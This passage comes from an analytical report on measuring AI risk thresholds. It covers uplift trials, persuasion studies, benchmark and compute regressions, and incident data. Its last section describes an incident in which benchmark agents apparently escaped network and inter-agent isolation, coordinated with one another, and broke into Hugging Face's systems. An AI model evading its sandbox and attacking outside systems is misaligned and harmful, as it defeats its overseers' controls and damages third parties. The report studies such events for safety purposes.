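People with AI also got further in the tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in cloning. A person who reaches the fifth step has already passed the fourth, so the results for these steps are not independent. In a model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people advance is between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six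 days earlier on average. Partial progress matters for a threshold because a real attacker might have longer than eight weeks, or a more skilled friend to help with the last step.

The trial was easier than a real project in some respects. It supplied a fully equipped laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so it could not measure how much AI helps someone obtain materials or combine the tasks into a complete project.

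### How much the trial could have missed

The power of a trial is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Suppose the true success rates are p<sub>0</sub> without AI and p<sub>1</sub> with it, and each group has n people. For a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, a normal approximation gives

power ≈ Φ( (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) / √[(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>) + p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))/n] − 1.645 )

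Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and 1.645 is the cut-off for the test.

Suppose AI really doubled completion of the core sequence, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. With 76 people per group, the expected difference of 0.066 is 1.37 times its standard error of 0.048. The power is therefore Φ(1.37 − 1.645) = Φ(−0.27), or roughly 40 percent. A trial of this size would miss a doubling more often than it found one. Solving for n at 80 percent power gives

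n ≈ (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.176 / 0.066² ≈ 250 people per group

Hong and colleagues' own calculation gives similar power, about 36 percent if AI doubled the odds of success and 73 percent if it tripled them. With 5 completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result, a success rate about two and a half times as high.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. Their sample size was adequate if 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group completed the core sequence. They expected 53 percent of the internet group to succeed at cell culture, close to the 55 percent observed. But they also expected 58.5 percent of that group to succeed at cloning and 42 percent at virus production, and only 18 and 12 percent did. Outside experts and experienced forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting that 12 percent would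 complete the core sequence without AI and 27 percent with it.

The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference. If a developer had to act whenever AI doubled a novice's chance of success, it could not decide from this trial whether to act, because the interval for the core sequence includes both 1 and 2. A rule that counted a non-significant result as safe would be easier to satisfy with a small trial than a large one.

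The trial had even less power to show who benefits most. Hong and colleagues tested whether the effect of AI on cell culture varied with participants' nonverbal reasoning, prior experience with biology, prior experience with AI or number of YouTube searches. They found no such variation, but detecting it takes many more people than detecting the overall effect. If a trial splits each group in half by experience, the estimated effect in each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two has four times the variance. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes about four times as many people.

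For each additional standard deviation of AI experience, the odds ratio for having AI was multiplied by an estimated 0.57, with an interval from 0.28 to 1.16. Given that interval, experienced users may have gained much less from AI than beginners, or slightly more.

Heavy users of the models did no better at cell culture than light users. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple rule that more AI use brings more success. But they assigned only access to AI, and participants chose how much to use it. If people who were stuck asked the models more questions, the comparison would make AI look less helpful than it was.

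### Larger gains at the computer

AI helped much more on written and computer-based tasks than in the wet-lab trial. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 percent with the internet alone and just over 17 percent with AI. The study describes people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5, which is the figure to compare with the wet-lab trial's 1.42.

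Only part of this study was randomised. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with science or engineering backgrounds to work on programming problems with or without AI. The other ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions and alternated between the two conditions by a fixed rule. The results for six of the eight problem sets come from these ten people. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability, but what someone learns from AI on one question may help with a later question without it, which would make the measured gain too small. A person who knows which condition comes next could also, even unintentionally, pick an easier question for it.

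The gains on those sets were still large. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, novices scored an average of 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it, while experts without AI scored 0.222. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices may have had longer.

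The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI scored 0.253 and the models alone scored 0.492. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI scored 0.278 and the best model alone scored 0.211. But a few participants found questions from that exam posted in full online, so they may have had help that the models lacked. This pattern suggests that an uplift study measures how well people use a model as well as how good the model is.

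One set, a long virology problem, showed no gain from AI. Participants averaged 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it. Everyone had received the scientific paper that described the method, so AI had less to add. The researchers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result hard to interpret.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a small laboratory pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees without laboratory experience attempted a three-day task with harmless bacteria. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. Three people with AI and one without it finished on the first attempt. If AI made no difference, a lead that large would still occur about a quarter of the time. With groups of five, only a gap of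 four people or more could have been statistically significant.

After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, and chemical analysis confirmed the intended product for three and two. By then experts had helped participants who got stuck, sometimes with writing a better prompt, so the comparison was no longer just between AI and the internet.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should describe how people use AI and where it fails, and should not aim for statistical significance. An earlier version of their set-up, which used video and speech, often gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. Observations like this can show which steps to test more cheaply in future. But a study of ten people can't provide a useful estimate of the amount of uplift, which is still needed when a threshold is stated as an amount.

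### Why written gains may not reach the bench

The computer-based study found much more uplift than the wet-lab trial. Both used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the difference. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using them. The two studies also gave participants tasks with different requirements.

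Suppose a novice works out a correct plan with probability k and carries out a correct plan with probability h. A written test measures only k, whereas success in the laboratory has probability k × h. If AI raises k from 0.2 to 0.8 and h is 0.1, success on the written test rises from 20 to 80 percent and success in the laboratory rises from 2 to 8 percent. Both are fourfold gains, but a trial with 76 people per group could easily miss the 6-point rise in the laboratory.

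The ratio itself can also shrink as people learn from failed experiments. Eight weeks of failures might raise k to 0.6 in the internet group. AI would then multiply success by only 1.3 and would mainly save time. The cell-culture results fit this account fairly well. In cloning, however, AI may not have raised k at all. The models frequently gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI requested materials sooner, but the two groups requested the right ones at similar rates.

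Carrying out the plan depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. For example, a novice has to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they are healthy. Both groups in the wet-lab trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A model that watched the work and corrected it might help more with h, although the Los Alamos volunteers found an early version of this distracting.

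A written test is therefore best treated as a measure of one factor in laboratory success. A high score shows that missing knowledge is less of an obstacle, but estimating success also requires h, which has to be measured with people working in a laboratory.

### Which part of the AI persuades

A trial that only gives or withholds AI cannot show which feature of the AI produced the effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) varied several features across three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a political issue before and after discussing the issue with one of 19 models. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

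The experiments covered model scale (measured by the computation used in the main phase of training), post-training, prompting and personalisation. Post-training is the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two methods aimed at persuasion. In the first, they fine-tuned a model on 9,000 successful dialogues. In the second, they generated at least 12 replies at each turn and used a separate model, called a reward model, to choose the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

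| Change | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training computation, all models | +1.59 |
| Ten times the training computation, identical post-training | +1.83 |
| Ten times the training computation, developers' own post-training | +0.32 (could be zero) |
| Reward model added to open models | +2.32 |
| Fine-tuning of open models on successful dialogues | +0.26 (could be zero) |
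| Reward model added to developers' finished models | +0.63 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Personalisation | +0.43 |

The two estimates for scale under different post-training show that post-training can confound the effect of scale. Developers post-train their models in different and mostly secret ways, so comparing finished products mixes the effects of scale and post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues gave a group of open models the same post-training, and the effect of scale became clear. However, the two models in this group with the most training computation were both from Meta's Llama family, and most of the smaller ones were from Alibaba's Qwen family, so a difference between the families could account for part of the effect.

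Post-training can affect persuasion more than scale does. Two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, while the fitted trend predicts a gain of only 3.2 points from a hundredfold increase in computation. A compute threshold for persuasion would have missed a small Llama model that can run on a laptop, even though the reward model raised it from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

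For the two persuasion methods, the researchers tested all four combinations and found no sign of an interaction (p = 0.56). If the methods don't interact, each gets the same credit whichever is added first. Credit can't be divided as clearly in the larger comparison between scale, prompting and post-training, because "ten times the computation" and "a better prompt" are changes of arbitrary size. The results can show what each specific change achieved, but not that post-training in general accounts for a fixed share of persuasion.

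Hackenburg and colleagues think that information is the main mediator of persuasion. Prompts that produced more factual claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. But the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the open models, which at that rate would explain about 0.35 points of its 2.32-point gain. Most of the gain would have to come from something else, such as better claims or better timing. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which matters for a harm threshold even when the gain in persuasion is small.

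### Practitioners' remedies and the wet-lab trial

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, during the wet-lab trial, and two of the trial's researchers also worked on the interview study. The trial therefore wasn't an attempt to follow the list of remedies that came out of the interviews, but comparing the two shows how much the remedies can achieve.

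| Threat to attribution | Proposed remedy | The wet-lab trial |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear control condition | State which tools AI replaces; agree on standard control conditions | Listed every permitted and blocked resource |
| Differences in skill with AI | Measure it, train everyone, balance the groups, adjust the analysis | Measured it and trained everyone, but did not balance the groups on it |
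| Silent updates to the model | Fixed, labelled versions for the whole study | Added new models during the study |
| Control group using AI, or learning from those who do | Monitoring, separation, blocked devices, an amnesty for people who confess | Locked-down laptops, separate rooms, an exit survey |
| Expectations about AI | Blind the assessors and analysts | Blinded both, but could not blind participants |
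| Drifting baseline | State the reference point and standardise it | Compared AI with the internet of 2025 without AI |

Contamination was probably a small problem. In the exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI for help with the study. Even if those four had received the full benefit of AI, the expected difference between the groups would have shrunk by only about 5 percent. Others may have used AI without admitting it, and an amnesty might have led more people to admit it, but contamination would have to be very common to hide a large effect.

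Expectations are harder to rule out because people know whether they are talking to an AI. Participants may try harder if they expect help, or give up sooner if they don't have AI. Blinding the assessors prevents biased marking but doesn't change how participants behave. In the wet-lab trial, confidence in AI fell over the eight weeks among participants who had it and rose among those who didn't. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, which is some evidence that expectations did not drive the result. Paskov and colleagues add that enthusiasm for AI may be part of its real effect, in which case researchers shouldn't try to remove it.

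Training everyone may not be enough to even out differences in AI skill. After the four-hour course, total use of the models still ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and about 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Random assignment prevents these differences from biasing the comparison on average, but they limit what the result applies to, since the trial measured uplift for people with this much training. One practitioner complained that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they might use it a few years after a model's release. A developer setting a threshold usually needs to know how well people might use it later, which no trial can measure directly.

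Paskov and colleagues considered only one of the nine problems in the interview study, unstable models, to be specific to language models. One practitioner saw a model start refusing requests it used to accept, even though its name had not changed. If an update reaches some participants before others, the people in one group no longer receive the same treatment. In the wet-lab trial, model changes reached the whole AI group at once, so the comparison with the control group remained fair, but the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models. GPT-5 was available for roughly the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The RNA task opened in session 23, so participants could use GPT-5 for most of it but for much less of the cell-culture work. Differences in results between tasks may therefore be partly due to which models were available.

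Fixed versions would have solved this, but the models tested would have been out of date by August. Hong and colleagues' choice suits finding out what novices could do with the best AI available that summer, but not a developer that wants to know how much one particular model contributes.

### Control conditions and baseline drift

The persuasion experiments show most clearly how much the choice of control condition matters. A conversation with GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 10.5 points compared with no persuasion, which is the effect of being persuaded by AI. Compared with reading a 200-word message by the same model, it moved them by only 3.6 points, which is the effect of making the persuasion interactive. Both figures are correct, and both come from randomised comparisons.

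The wet-lab trial likewise estimates what the AI of mid-2025 added to an internet without AI. This is a reasonable way to measure how far AI as a whole has changed what novices can do. To measure the marginal risk of a new model, a developer would instead need a control group with access to older models, because novices can already use those.

If evaluators always compare a new model with the latest one, a threshold for marginal risk could allow a large total increase in risk through steps too small to cross it. One of Paskov and colleagues' practitioners called this the "boiling frog" problem. For example, if each new model raised a novice's chance of success by 10 percent relative to the model before it, no single release would look alarming, but after ten releases the chance would be about 2.6 times as high (1.1<sup>10</sup>).

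A fixed baseline avoids this but becomes harder to reproduce every year. Search engines now include AI answers, which Hong and colleagues had to block, and people who have never used a language model are increasingly rare. The standard control conditions that Paskov and colleagues propose would make studies easier to compare. Researchers would still have to choose between the two reference points, because a decision about one release needs a different reference point from a decision about AI as a whole.

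A trial could answer both questions by giving one group the internet alone, another an older model and a third the new model. But comparing the two models would require many more people. If success rates were 6.6 percent with the internet alone, 10 percent with the older model and 13.2 percent with the new one, the formula that gave 250 people per group for comparing the new model with the internet alone would give about 1,200 per group for comparing the two models. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. One practitioner suggested using phased product releases as natural experiments, which could supply enough participants at much lower cost when the order of access is unrelated to users' skill.

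## Comparisons across many models

A randomised trial that compares two models may need more than a thousand people per group. Benchmark scores cost far less to collect and are available for thousands of released models. An analyst can plot these scores against each model's release date, training compute or score on a general capability index, then fit a curve and find where it reaches a threshold.

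With release date t in years, a common choice is

logit P(success) = a + bt

which reaches a success rate of p∗ at t∗ = (logit p∗ − a)/b. If a = −2 and b = 1, success starts at 12 percent and reaches 50 percent after two years.

The slope b describes whole agent systems, because newer models usually run in newer scaffolds. If better models add 0.6 to the log-odds each year and better scaffolds add 0.4, the fitted slope is 1. Someone who credited the whole slope to the models would expect new models to go from log-odds of −2 to 0, or 50 percent, in two years even in the original scaffold. It would actually take 2/0.6 ≈ 3.3 years.

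The analyst could give the scaffold's date its own term in the regression, but this works only if that date varies separately from the model's. Correlation between the two dates, called collinearity, multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by roughly 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. At r = 0.95, the variance is about 10 times as large, so the analyst would need about ten times as many models for the same precision. At r = 1, the data determine only the sum of the two effects. That sum is enough to forecast when agent systems will cross a threshold, provided that models and scaffolds both keep improving at their past rates, but not to estimate how much risk a developer would avoid by holding back the model alone.

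### Few models in the same scaffold

Collinearity would matter less if researchers regularly ran old and new models in the same scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked for such results on nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of the models on their list in one scaffold. They then did 21,730 runs of their own with nine models, which cost about $40,000.

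Six of the nine benchmarks had results for only one scaffold, which may suit some models better than others. On Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on real websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so a leaderboard using only one of these scaffolds would have favoured one company's models.

Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark also beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons on two other benchmarks. Rising scores on a benchmark may therefore partly reflect the work people have put into scaffolds for it.

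Kapoor and colleagues report that GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 on Online Mind2Web, while Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577 for nearly the same accuracy. They present the difference as an effect of the scaffold, but the model changed too, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Like one of Paskov and colleagues' practitioners, they also found that some providers change a model without changing its name.

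### Gains on the hardest tasks

Capability thresholds usually concern hard tasks, so it matters whether newer models have improved more on those than on easy ones. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, compared models from before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. They began with METR's data on software tasks. These are the yearly gains in success, in percentage points:

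| Time a person needs | Before | After | After, as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

The fastest gains seem to have moved to harder tasks. But the predictions in the last column come from a Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, in which models improve equally at everything. It gives each AI model one ability θ and each task one difficulty b:

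logit P(success) = θ − b

When θ rises steadily, the success rate P rises at a speed proportional to P(1 − P), which is greatest at 50 percent. If θ rises by 1 a year, success on a task at 50 percent initially rises by 25 percentage points a year, and success on a task at 5 percent by about 5. As models get better, harder tasks reach the steep middle of the curve and easy ones approach 100 percent. The Rasch model therefore correctly predicts the fastest improvement on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes.

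On tasks longer than four hours, the success rate rose about 8 points a year faster than the model predicted. This is only weak evidence of an extra gain on hard tasks, because the same model overestimates the gain on tasks of 1 to 4 minutes by 14 points.

Better scaffolds could also explain the 8 points. When Meng and colleagues kept only results from a scaffold that both older and newer models had used, only one newer model remained for the longest tasks, and it was not a reasoning model. Nobody can fill this gap by running the older models in newer scaffolds, because developers no longer offer the best models from before September 2024.

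Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems in which the model writes a program directly from the problem statement, without a scaffold. Their data cover 66 models and 1,055 problems, which the contests had already rated easy, medium or hard. They estimated each model's ability θ from the easy and medium problems alone, kept it fixed, and then fitted the hard problems with

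logit P(success) = αθ + c + δ × post

Here c adjusts for the difficulty of each problem, and post is 1 for models released after the September 2024 cut-off and 0 for earlier ones. The slope α is how strongly success on hard problems depends on general ability, and δ is newer models' success on hard problems beyond what their results on the other problems predict.

Newer models also tend to have higher ability, so a larger α fits the data nearly as well as a larger δ, and the data can't determine both. Meng and colleagues therefore estimated δ at several fixed values of α. With α = 1, which treats hard problems like the rest, δ is 0.40 (95 percent interval 0.16 to 0.67), enough to raise success on hard problems from 18 to 25 percent. Their best estimate of α, 0.83, gives a δ of 0.74. The effect disappears only if α is above about 1.22.

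OpenAI's models account for much of this result. Before a small correction for bias, δ was 0.45 with all the models and 0.15 without OpenAI's. When Meng and colleagues resampled whole families of models, the interval included zero, so the extra gain may not appear in a new developer's models.

Since LiveCodeBench uses no scaffold, newer scaffolds can't explain the extra gain. The cause could still be reasoning training, larger models or more computation at run time, all of which changed at about the same time. Older models still did worse on hard problems even with ten attempts, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. δ measures only the additional gain on hard problems, not the model's share of all progress. On long agent tasks, it remains unknown how much of the progress comes from the model and how much from the scaffold.

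A forecast from easier problems would have been about 7 points too low for a threshold on hard problems of this kind. Testers therefore need some results at the difficulty the threshold describes.

### What a capability index measures

A general capability index can replace the release date in the regression. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Gringras and Salahshoor used in their audit. The scaffold problem remains, though, because if newer scaffolds raised some of the scores that go into an index, they also raised the index.

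Latent-factor models try to separate ability from other influences on scores. They treat each benchmark score as a weighted sum of a few hidden abilities, plus an error specific to that benchmark:

x = Lf + e

In this equation, x is the list of one model's scores, f is its hidden abilities, L is the set of weights, and e covers problems such as confusing wording or wrong answer keys. Psychologists use the same equation for people. But larger AI models do better on nearly every benchmark, so an apparent "general ability" may mostly reflect size.

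In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns addresses this by letting size influence the abilities:

f = w log n + u

Kearns's structured capabilities model separates each of an AI model's abilities into a part explained by size and a part, u, that size doesn't explain. Size is measured by the number of parameters, n, and w is the effect of size on each ability. Kearns fitted the structured capabilities model to the scores of 4,395 openly available AI models on 19 reasoning tasks.

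An ordinary latent-factor model of these scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variance that the tasks share. The structured model, which included size and put the scores on a logistic scale, produced three large factors, with 41, 36 and 14 percent. The change of scale explains nearly all of this difference, although Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. When Kearns fitted a version with the logistic scale but without size, its three largest factors accounted for 41, 37 and 14 percent. Including size improved the fit by two standard measures that penalise complexity, but the version without it did better on other measures.

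Kearns also tested whether the estimated abilities predict scores on a new task. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the abilities from the other 18, related them to the remaining task using the lowest 80 percent of its scores, and then predicted the top 20 percent. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method that ignores benchmark error and 3.56 for size alone. The improvement on the earlier method could easily be chance (p = 0.64), and about 70 percent of it comes from one task. The much larger error for size alone matters more for thresholds because it suggests that size is a poor guide to which models will score highest.

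As Kearns acknowledges, the structured model is purely observational, so its size term would also capture the effects of any better training data or newer methods that larger models tended to have. Developers may also release only the models that did well in private tests, so the released models may not represent all those they train.

### Old vulnerabilities and unpublished ones

Models can also do well on a benchmark because they have already seen the answers. Newer models have usually trained on more recent text, so exposure to the answers can rise with release date, as scaffold quality does.

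This is a particular concern for tests that use known software flaws, since advisories, exploits and fixes are often public. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested agent systems on 209 publicly disclosed flaws and in five software environments whose solutions were not public. For each disclosed flaw, a system had to produce a working attack and, separately, a repair that stopped the known one. OpenCode and Claude Code are scaffolds:

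| System | Attacks | Repairs | Repairs minus attacks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 201 | 178 | −11.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode | 161 | 175 | +6.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 167 | 120 | −22.5 |

The comparison between the two OpenAI models is the cleanest because they ran in the same scaffold. GPT-5.5, the newer model, succeeded at 40 more attacks but only 3 more repairs. In OpenCode, this shifted the balance towards attack by 17.7 points (interval 9.3 to 26.0). GPT-5.5 may have seen more of the public reports during training, but published fixes would probably have helped it with repairs too, so exposure seems unlikely to explain most of the shift.

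Opus 4.7 succeeded at 34 fewer attacks than GPT-5.5, but the two models ran in different scaffolds. The gap could come from the models, the scaffolds, or how well each model suited its scaffold. Running Opus in OpenCode would have held the scaffold constant.

The five nonpublic environments included flaws that Heldt and colleagues had reported privately and that had no fix when tested. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.36 for attack and 0.19 for repair. These look far worse than the results on disclosed flaws, where the systems succeeded at 77 to 96 percent of attacks and 57 to 85 percent of repairs. The comparison doesn't establish that the lack of published answers caused the drop, because no model appears in both sets of results, the nonpublic tasks allowed partial credit, and those tasks may have been harder. To isolate the effect of published answers, researchers would need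 to run the same systems on old and new flaws of similar difficulty with the same scoring. Even a flaw with no public solution could have appeared in a model's training data.

Four of the seven systems in the nonpublic comparison used the same scaffold, OpenCode. Their attack scores ranged from 0.04 for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 0.59 for GLM-5.3. Differences in scaffold can't explain that spread, although OpenCode may suit some of these models better than others. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three, so which has the higher average could depend on the mix of software tested.

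The repair scores may also overstate how well the systems defend software. In the nonpublic environments, after the original exploit stopped working, another exploit still succeeded in 92 of 524 further checks, though some of those checks were on unfinished repairs.

Another way to limit exposure is to test models only on problems published after their release. When Meng and colleagues did this with contest problems, newer models still showed an extra gain on hard ones. However, the restriction left about 15 percent of the data, and models from different periods faced different problems. Agents with web access can still find answers during a test. Kapoor and colleagues found eight such cases on one benchmark.

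### Training computation and algorithmic progress

Training computation is another common choice for the regression, and regulators also use it as a proxy for risk. Outsiders often have to estimate it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for GPT-4, with a 90 percent interval spanning a factor of about five. If the interval is centred on the estimate on a logarithmic scale, it runs from about 0.9 to 4.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which includes the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Errors in such estimates also tend to flatten the slope of a regression of scores on computation.

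A bigger problem for a fixed limit is algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods that let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If the computation required falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that once took C<sub>0</sub> operations takes C<sub>0</sub>/g<sup>t</sup> after t years. For a capability that takes 10<sup>25</sup> operations today:

| Yearly reduction | Operations needed in two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
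|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 7 months |

All four rates come from the literature. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of roughly 2 to 6, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) uses about 3, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. The rate also depends on what an estimate includes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after the main phase of training add another factor of 3 a year, which would raise a rate of 3 to 9.

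These estimates also have a collinearity problem, because later methods were used in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites growth of about 4.1 times a year in the computation used to train notable models, and argues that many measured gains may depend more on scale than on the date. If new methods mainly help very large runs, smaller runs are improving more slowly than the headline rate. A developer with 10<sup>24</sup> operations might then have to wait well over two years to match what 10<sup>25</sup> operations can achieve today.

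The case for a fixed computation limit is mostly practical. Developers can predict computation before training, and regulators can check it more easily than a judgement about danger. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a limit can trigger an audit before training starts and spares smaller developers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that capability tests can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, whereas a computation limit applies whatever the danger turns out to be. But this advantage holds only for models above the limit.

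Critics object that developers can make models more capable without crossing a compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three ways to do this: using more computation at run time, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training computation. It quotes Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

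*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests replacing training computation with a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time computation. The sum would match capability more closely. But users can change how much run-time computation they use after release, so a regulator could no longer know the figure in advance.

Supporters and critics also disagree about whether the limit should rise or fall. *The Closing Window* argues that it must fall as training becomes more efficient, because a dangerous model could otherwise fall below it. But Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher limit to ease the burden on local companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably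 pass the EU's limit within months and that the European Commission had not committed to changing it.

Whether a computation limit should fall or rise over time depends on its purpose. A limit meant to catch a particular dangerous capability has to fall as models need less computation to reach that capability. A limit meant to cover only the few most advanced models has to rise, because the computation used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year.

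EU law allows some correction. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, a model that passes the limit is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can also designate models below it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer whose model is above the limit can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission must update the thresholds when necessary.

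Like Koessler and colleagues, *Beyond Training* (2026) would use computation limits as a first screen, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would use capability tests to adjust the limit over time. For this to work, regulators would also have to test some models below the limit. If they tested only those above it, they would not find out when a dangerous capability no longer required that much computation.

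## Incidents and deployed systems

Harm thresholds concern what happens outside tests, and incident records are the most direct evidence of that. One well-documented incident is enough to show that a harm is possible under some conditions. Estimating how likely the harm is also requires a count of the occasions on which it could have happened, known as the exposure. Attributing the harm to the model requires a comparison group, such as similar systems running an older model.

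The expected number of incident reports is roughly

reports = E × p × r

Here E is the exposure (such as the number of agent runs), p is the probability of harm in each run, and r is the share of harms that someone notices and reports. If reports double, the cause could be twice as many runs, twice the risk per run or twice the share reported. Reports would also double if the number of runs quadrupled while the risk per run halved.

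A record in an incident database may not describe a harm. The OECD's monitor, which labels news stories as AI incidents or hazards, logged OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra twice in five days. OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) covers the launch. OECD's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Raises Concerns Over Academic Integrity and Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) covers complaints that the model cited earlier mathematical research poorly, along with warnings about its hacking abilities. Counting these entries would measure press attention more than harm.

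### What came together at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Some got around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

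Two investigations followed. OpenAI described its own in *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Several unusual conditions were present together:

| Condition | In the incident | Evidence on its separate effect |
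|---|---|---|
| Model | About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol | Shares of participants only |
| Safeguards | Misuse classifiers off, no production instructions, no automatic review | A later test that changed two things together |
| Network access | No direct internet access, but a shared internal service with unknown flaws | None |
| Number of agents | Tens of thousands launched, about 1,200 exchanging messages, about 700 in the attack | None |
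| Tasks | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 | Comparison with the other 700 |
| Reasoning budget | A range, in some cases far above what OpenAI's products allow | Participation at each level |

The evidence is strongest for the tasks because the number of each kind is known. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. The other 700 tasks were solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one [(0.93/198)/(0.07/700)]. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets could be more likely to join the message board. These findings overlap because an agent with an impossible task keeps working for longer. Running time is therefore a mediator, and adjusting for it would remove part of the tasks' effect.

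The 95 percent figure for the research model is its share of the participants, so it doesn't show that the model's agents were more likely to be involved than Sol's. The research model's rate of involvement would have been 19 times Sol's if OpenAI had launched equal numbers of agents with each model, but the rates would have been equal if 95 percent of the launched agents had run the research model. METR gives the number launched only as tens of thousands across several models.

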